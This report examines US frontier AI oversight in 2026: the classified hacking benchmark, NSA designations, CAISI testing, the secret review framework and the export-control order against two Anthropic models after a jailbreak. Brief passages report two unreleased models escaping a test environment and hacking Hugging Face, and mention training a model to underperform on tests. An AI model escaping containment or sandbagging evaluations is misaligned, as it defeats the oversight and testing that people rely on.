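The June 2026 order bases coverage on a direct test of a model's hacking ability. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for this ability, consulting other offices. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's head. If the model is covered, the developer can then offer it for review before release.

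NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a better basis for oversight than Biden's order, because the benchmark can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Coverage would depend on how good a model is at hacking, regardless of its size or training cost. A longer version of the argument on the law and policy site Just Security criticizes the administration for undermining this approach by refusing to make the review binding.

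In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a model may look unremarkable by itself but become a potent hacking tool when connected to other software, so he would assess the whole system. He argues that if the definition of what is covered is too narrow, dangerous capabilities will be released without evaluation, and if it is too broad, the work will exhaust the few people qualified to do it. The benchmark threshold also means little unless the agencies fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, since all of these affect the score.

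A capability test also comes later than a compute test, because it can't be run until the model exists. In a voluntary system, the government sees only what developers choose to show it. The NSA wants access to all AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The administration's unpublished framework apparently makes the definition less precise. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If officials take "state-of-the-art" literally, a model could lose its covered status because a competitor released a better one, even if the older model was still just as good at hacking. In mid-October,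 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the things the public did not know.

### What a hacking test leaves out

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very helpful for building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, wants the designation to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he argues, the government may not see other dangers until they materialise.

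Hacking is a practical place to start. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a system, whereas a laboratory trial like Active Site's is slow and can still leave a wide range of possible answers. The cyber test will probably also catch many of the general-purpose models that are strongest in biology, since the leading developers tend to improve many skills at once. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but those findings do not make a model "covered".

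Specialised biological models are a bigger gap. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon, while some specialised models could also increase the maximum harm such a weapon could do. These specialised models may be small and have no hacking ability. Biden's threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered a model with 10 billion parameters once it had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens of mostly biological data. None of the three rules now in force has a lower threshold for biological models.

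The other omission concerns models that a company keeps for itself. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the NSA to consider them explicitly, because developers use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. The order lets developers submit models "under development", but it counts the review period back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it sets no review dates for a model with no such release planned.

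Unreleased models can do damage. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. At least one of the models was unreleased, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

### Choosing models one at a time

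Officials can also decide about a particular model without a general test. The Commerce Department did this in June, when it applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 seven weeks before the benchmark was due. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary. A jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted it, without formal testing or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

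This approach lets officials respond to dangers that existing rules don't cover. If someone discovers a jailbreak after a model's release, the model's training compute and its score on a test with the safeguards off stay the same, so only a new decision can take the jailbreak into account. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes how the administration has used this power, accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model and that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate.

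One objection to discretion is that it makes favouritism easy. A president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor release a similar one, perhaps because his family had invested in the competitor. Companies also can't plan for a rule that officials make up case by case. The EU limits this problem by listing criteria in the AI Act for the Commission to use when it designates a model below the compute threshold, so the developer can argue about whether its model meets them.

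The American capability test may have begun as a series of case-by-case decisions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of documents withheld in a lawsuit. The index lists messages to AI companies, the earliest from 25 June, about who could use "a covered model" before release. The framework is dated 31 July. Unless officials applied the label afterwards, they were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the rules.

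### The exclusion of open-weight models

Executive Order 14409 does not mention open-weight models. The news that they are exempt comes from press accounts of a White House meeting on 4 August, where officials went through the framework with AI companies. Axios' sources said that the framework excludes open models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption. It may not last, since Mitchell's sources said that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

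Supporters of the exclusion can point out that a voluntary American review would not have reached the strongest Chinese open models anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes this argument in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He describes the framework as a way to cooperate before models are released, and treats limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate issue. The administration could limit their use in other ways, such as restricting trade or making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches.

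The exclusion may also help competition. American companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic would face fewer obstacles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition. Anyone can also test an open model once it is released, so the public depends less on the government to find its dangers.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so the last chance to fix a dangerous one is before release, which is when the framework would have the government review it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that openness can make a model easier to evaluate but harder to control. Matthew Ferren, writing with Nguyen, adds that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight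 systems.

The effect on competition could also go the other way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expects the exclusion to help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan reports that American open-weight developers worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The point about Chinese companies does not justify exempting American open-weight models, whose developers could take part in a voluntary review, though it is a good reason not to expect much from one. The exemption has probably mattered little so far. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking, so a threshold set near the frontier might not have covered it. The exemption will matter more if open-weight models catch up.

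### The dispute over a secret threshold

The threshold and the benchmark are both classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, which contains the rules for taking part, but the White House decided to show it only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

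There are good reasons to hide the test questions. Models learn from material on the internet, so a published test soon measures memory as well as skill. This may be why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench with newer flaws. Published questions could also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA is worried about. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. A developer that knew the passing score might stop just short of it or train its model to underperform on the test, but this matters less while the system is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part.

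Secrecy makes it hard for companies to plan. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". Small developers are worse off, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft that others never saw. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts. But it warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

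The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text. Allen (2026), of Protect Democracy, explains the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government first produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, which Marcus (2026) published in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework, despite a September agreement with the group, which The Information mentions in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

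The government now says that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption is for classified information, but in August a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified, defending the decision to keep it private by saying that officials do not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Perhaps someone classified the framework later, or the official was speaking imprecisely.

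Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is sensible because the government could, without revealing any test questions, publish what kinds of skill it tests, roughly how capable a model must be to be covered, and how a developer can challenge a decision.

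Even with publication, the NSA's director would still help set the standard and then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their staff could catch mistakes in a classified benchmark, but a small company would still need published rules to tell whether its next model is likely to be covered.

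## Reviewing a model before release

The United States has two arrangements for testing AI models before their release. CAISI tests them under agreements with individual developers, the oldest of which date from August 2024. Executive Order 14409 added the second in June 2026. The NSA decides which models this arrangement covers, and developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither gives the testers the power to stop a release.

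### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. Clause (a) covered the classified benchmark and threshold. Clause (b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and listed three things the framework should allow a developer to do.

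The first step is to ask whether a model under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for officials to answer and does not require the NSA director to get the developer's consent before deciding. The NSA could presumably test a model already on sale as any customer might, but it needs the developer's help to test one that only the developer has.

The second is to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although some press accounts, such as Breaking Defense (2026), describe it as 30 days before publication. The public may wait longer, so the practical delay to a general release can exceed 30 days, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Thirty days is the maximum,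 so a developer could offer a week.

This access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure, which protect the developer from its reviewers. The limit on use is important because the NSA hacks foreign computers to gather intelligence, and a model that is good at hacking would help it do so. The government is also a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

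The third is to work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for settling disagreements.

Clause (c) says that section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 of the order preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could apply export controls to two Anthropic models ten days later without contradicting the text. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reads the clause too broadly when it describes it as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because it does not invoke a statute that would allow one.

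Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

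Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked draft of the order. The draft is almost identical to the order Trump signed twelve days later and contains the same licensing clause, word for word. The main difference is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The final version also names the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft named only the NIST director. The change in who is named may reflect a dispute between Commerce, which wanted to keep its leading role in testing, and the intelligence agencies, which wanted to take over that role. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute.

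Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker", as Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reported. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, had called him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would work like a licensing system and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan.

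Gizmodo also mentions reports that the problem was the guest list, because several chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources instead thought that Trump "just hates regulation". Most of this comes from unnamed people, but Trump's public explanation is close to the argument about China that Sacks reportedly made to him.

The industry was divided over the draft. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Trump's political allies were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him that week to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that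 threaten national security.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that 90 days was a real cost, since a company that took part would release its model later than a competitor that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed to a recent period when companies released six models in three months. If all six developers used the full review period and their models arrived at even intervals, a new one would arrive every 15 days or so. The average number under review at once would be

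90 ÷ 15 = 6 under the draft, and 30 ÷ 15 = 2 under the final order.

The cut in review time from 90 days to 30 probably did less damage to a review limited to hacking than it would have done to one that included biology. The same staff could still spend as many working days on each model, because three times as many people could work on each one for a third as long. The shorter window mainly rules out tests that take a long time however many people run them. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 30. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of only 15.4 hours to solve AISI's hardest cyber range.

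### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on 4 August that these companies and Meta had not seen the details. Perhaps they had seen the draft but not the final version.

Officials presented the framework to companies at staff-level meetings later that day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios later reported that the officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. Press accounts of the contents come from people who were at the meetings or heard about them, and some details may be wrong.

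Under the framework as Axios described it, models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. "Employees" would have limited access to the model during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. Limiting their access would reduce the danger from companies using unreleased models internally, but it could keep engineers from fixing the problems that testers found. Reading "employees" as government employees would fit the order better, since the order attaches the insider-risk requirements to the government's access.

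The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Results from these models are more relevant, because a model's abilities can differ between versions, as they did with Mythos Preview. But testing this late leaves a company less time to act on the results and makes it more likely to have to postpone its launch.

A month later, according to Axios, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. A White House official replied that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into practice.

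People defending the decision not to publish the document have cited national security and said that the document is still changing, according to Mitchell. The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish rules and then revise them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege.

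The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the open questions about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. At the end of that month, the government again withheld the text in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The White House has since published deadlines for its separate accord with six developers, but these do not show how the August framework works.

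### How CAISI's role differs from the NSA's

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, made the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements, a change that MeriTalk says reflects the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

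Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also cover research and testing after release and allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Companies can use the results to improve their models, but officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

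| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of agency | Civilian, in the Commerce Department | Intelligence agency, in the Department of War |
| Basis for its role | Agreements with five developers | Executive Order 14409 |
| Risks it examines | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and others | Hacking |
| Main decision | What to test, and what to advise the developer | Whether a model is a covered frontier model |
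| Power to stop a release | None | None under the order |

The NSA has an advantage over CAISI, whose experts, Kahn points out, do not necessarily have access to classified information about threats or the intelligence agencies' advanced hacking expertise. An NSA analyst may know which defences foreign hackers can already get past and can judge whether a model would add to their abilities. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, but that officials now felt ready to take a model and test it themselves.

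CAISI has the broader view of risk and an established relationship with developers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has made it their main government contact for testing commercial AI. Yet the order does not mention CAISI. The agencies had to consult NIST, its parent body, when they designed the benchmark and the framework, but NIST is not among the offices the NSA director must consult before designating a model. A company could have CAISI test its model, ask the NSA whether the model is covered, and then go through a second round of tests. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which might reduce the duplication.

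CAISI can also publish more easily, although that may be changing. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of China's Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction either did not cover Chinese models or had ended by then.

### A calendar for an invented model

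Suppose a company plans to give a new model, Heron, to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public four weeks later. The company wants the government to have the full 30 days. The dates are invented, but responsibilities are divided as the order specifies.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company asks whether Heron is covered | The company, because asking is voluntary |
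| 22 January | The NSA designates Heron as a covered frontier model | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| 30 January | The company gives the government access | The company |
| 30 January to 28 February | Officials test Heron, and the two sides choose the partners | Officials choose the tests; the company and the government choose the partners together |
| 1 March | The partners receive Heron | The company |
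| 29 March | The company releases Heron to the public | The company |

Heron reaches the public 58 days after the government gets access and 84 days after the first inquiry. Under the May draft, access could have begun on 1 December 2026. If Heron was not ready to hand over until 30 January, a full 90-day review would have delayed the partner release until 30 April and the public release until 28 May.

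This calendar has a gap before 22 January. The NSA must know how good Heron is at hacking before designating it, but the order provides for government access only to models already covered. The company might run the benchmark under supervision or let the NSA test an early copy, in which case officials would have some access to the model for longer than 30 days.

If the NSA decides that Heron is not covered, the company can release it without this review, though CAISI may still test it under an agreement. If Heron is covered, the designation shows that the model is capable enough to need closer testing. The designation alone does not mean that the review has gone badly, and the company may have good safeguards.

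Suppose on 15 February a tester finds a jailbreak that makes Heron write working attacks on hospital software. The order does not specify what should happen next. The company could spend a week building a better filter, give officials the remaining week to test it and still keep to its date. It could also postpone the release, start with fewer partners, or decide that the officials are exaggerating and go ahead. Even if officials find another jailbreak on 28 February, section 3 does not let them delay the release, and the order provides no appeal process if they and the company disagree about the results.

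Officials who thought the release too dangerous would need another legal power to block it, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June. The company would know this and might also hope to sell Heron to federal agencies, so it could find an informal request hard to refuse. Some critics therefore see the review as licensing in practice, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues.

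The company would have a stronger position if officials ran out of time, because it could go ahead on 1 March without an answer. Under a licensing system, it would have to wait for one.

### Objections and the administration's replies

The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could escape a useful review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if officials have too little time to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. The reported logs and secure storage are a sensible response, but outsiders cannot judge how good they are.

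Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources would be available for technical work such as the benchmark. A testing team short of staff or computers might spend most of a 30-day window waiting for them.

The administration gives its general answer to calls for stronger rules in the order's opening section, where it attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. That is a reason to keep the review light, but it does not address the concern about developers who stay out. The clearest gap is open-weight models, which the administration promotes even though its own review leaves them out. On the day officials told companies that the framework did not cover these models, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the world to prefer American open-source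 AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about the quality of the evidence. It proposes that outside research centres check the NSA's assessments. It accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers that manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Government officials would still make the final decision. A 30-day window would leave little time for a second assessment after the first, so the centres would probably have to work alongside the NSA.

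Smaller companies object most to the secrecy. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers largely missed the preview that the leading companies received. Companies that did not attend must decide whether to join the process without having seen its terms. Axios reported that a White House official replied that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Smaller companies were present on 4 August, which supports this. Axios' sources also expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework, so those companies may lose little for now.

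Other critics disagree about what should replace the current system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the current system could become more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency run the reviews openly. Congress and the public could question a civilian reviewer more easily, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge what a model adds to foreign hackers' abilities.

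In May, when the order seemed dead, Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued for a settled process. Without one, they said, the government would still get access to models, but through private deals whose terms varied from case to case, and it might rush into much harsher rules after a serious attack. Their argument supports having a framework, but a secret one provides only part of the benefit, because only officials and the companies that have seen it know what process to follow.

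## Restricting a model by legal order

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department relied on export control law, and no court has decided whether that law allows such a requirement. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its own new models at officials' request, without a legal order.

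### What an executive order can compel

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but he normally needs authority from Congress to compel a private company. Trump could order the NSA, a federal agency, to develop a hacking benchmark, but he could not make OpenAI submit its models to that benchmark unless a statute allowed it. Biden's reporting requirement applied to companies because he based it on the Defense Production Act. Trump's June order does not rely on such a law, so it binds only federal agencies.

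Presidents can also put pressure on a company by withdrawing the government's business. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge temporarily blocked both actions in March, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Losing government business can be expensive, but the company can still sell to everyone else.

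### Three laws that could support an order

| Law | Whom it reaches | Procedure | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to foreign nationals in the United States | A private letter can take effect at once | Mainly whether the order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | People and companies dealing with foreign countries or nationals | The president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | Whether the act covers the measure, and whether an exemption applies |
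| Defense Production Act | American companies, even if no foreigner is involved | The president finds that an order promotes national defence | Whether the act allows that particular demand, and whether the demand is constitutional |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for exports of sensitive technology. It also covers *deemed exports*, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. For example, if a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

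BIS normally writes public rules, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. A company that receives a letter can still argue that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to win by showing only that the evidence was weak.

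The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia, so it seems suited to restricting remote use of a model. However, the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis than export control law for limiting access to a model. It also notes that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

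The Defense Production Act can apply to a sale between two Americans. Biden used Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information. Title I, which is much stronger and carries criminal penalties, lets the president put government orders ahead of others, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

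The act is better suited to forcing a company to supply a model, as Hegseth wanted to do, than to restricting one. An official who wanted to restrict a model could try the act's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but has barely used it since. Keeping a model from nearly everyone would be an unusual use of a rationing power, and a court might well object.

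The act's powers may also no longer be in force, because their last known extension ran only to September 2026. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, a separate part of the act that covers funding. That shows part of the programme continued, but not that the president can still give orders under Title I.

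### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

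Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the problem first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed it with American officials on 12 June, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Jassy was reportedly concerned about frontier models in general, not just Anthropic's.

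The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Mitchell that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official said export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. But a person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company received no detailed account of the concerns before the order. Both versions could be true if officials asked for a pause without sharing much evidence.

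Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

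The administration gave several reasons:

- **The jailbreak.** The official who spoke to Mitchell said that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards.
- **Foreign spies.** Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.
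- **Time to prepare.** Mitchell's source also said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks.

These reasons would need different remedies. A better filter could deal with the jailbreak, but keeping out foreign spies would require Anthropic to know who its customers were. An American official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic built a new filter, so the jailbreak was probably the main concern.

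### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow. The company said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that it turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that if this were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

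The company later tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. For these tasks, an attacker such as a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not get from other models.

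This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. If Amazon's technique had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on harder tasks, it could have exposed abilities that Haiku does not have. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of this. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

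Officials who saw the report on 12 June could reasonably have wanted a few days to find out how much the technique could do. They had less reason to think that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter making the same point as Anthropic, and people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the model days before its launch. The order did not apply to OpenAI or Google, but Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, said that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect similar abilities in those companies' models.

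Because the order singled out Anthropic, some people suspected it was revenge for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out of his building. The administration said the order had nothing to do with the dispute. Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, but they have not publicly explained why comparable models remained on sale.

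### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick based the letter on a rule about *military-intelligence end uses*, which covers users from a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including allies. He also cited a part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for identifying such technology. They also asked why officials saw a risk of military use and whether they had held other models to the same standard.

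A more basic legal problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might control:

- *Model weights*, the parameters themselves, are the easiest to treat as technology. Sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint, but customers do not get them.
- *Outputs*, the model's answers, might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop something already under export control, such as certain hacking software.
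- *Access* is the ability to send questions to a model that runs on Anthropic's computers. Export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of remote use of American software.

Lutnick's letter covered all three because it required a licence for the models as a whole. Its legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. But as Rozenshtein points out, some of those employees might have been the people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

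Under the rules on deemed exports, the government must show that Anthropic "releases" technology when it lets a foreigner use the model. Harvard Law Review questions whether such use counts as a release. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The rules also exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

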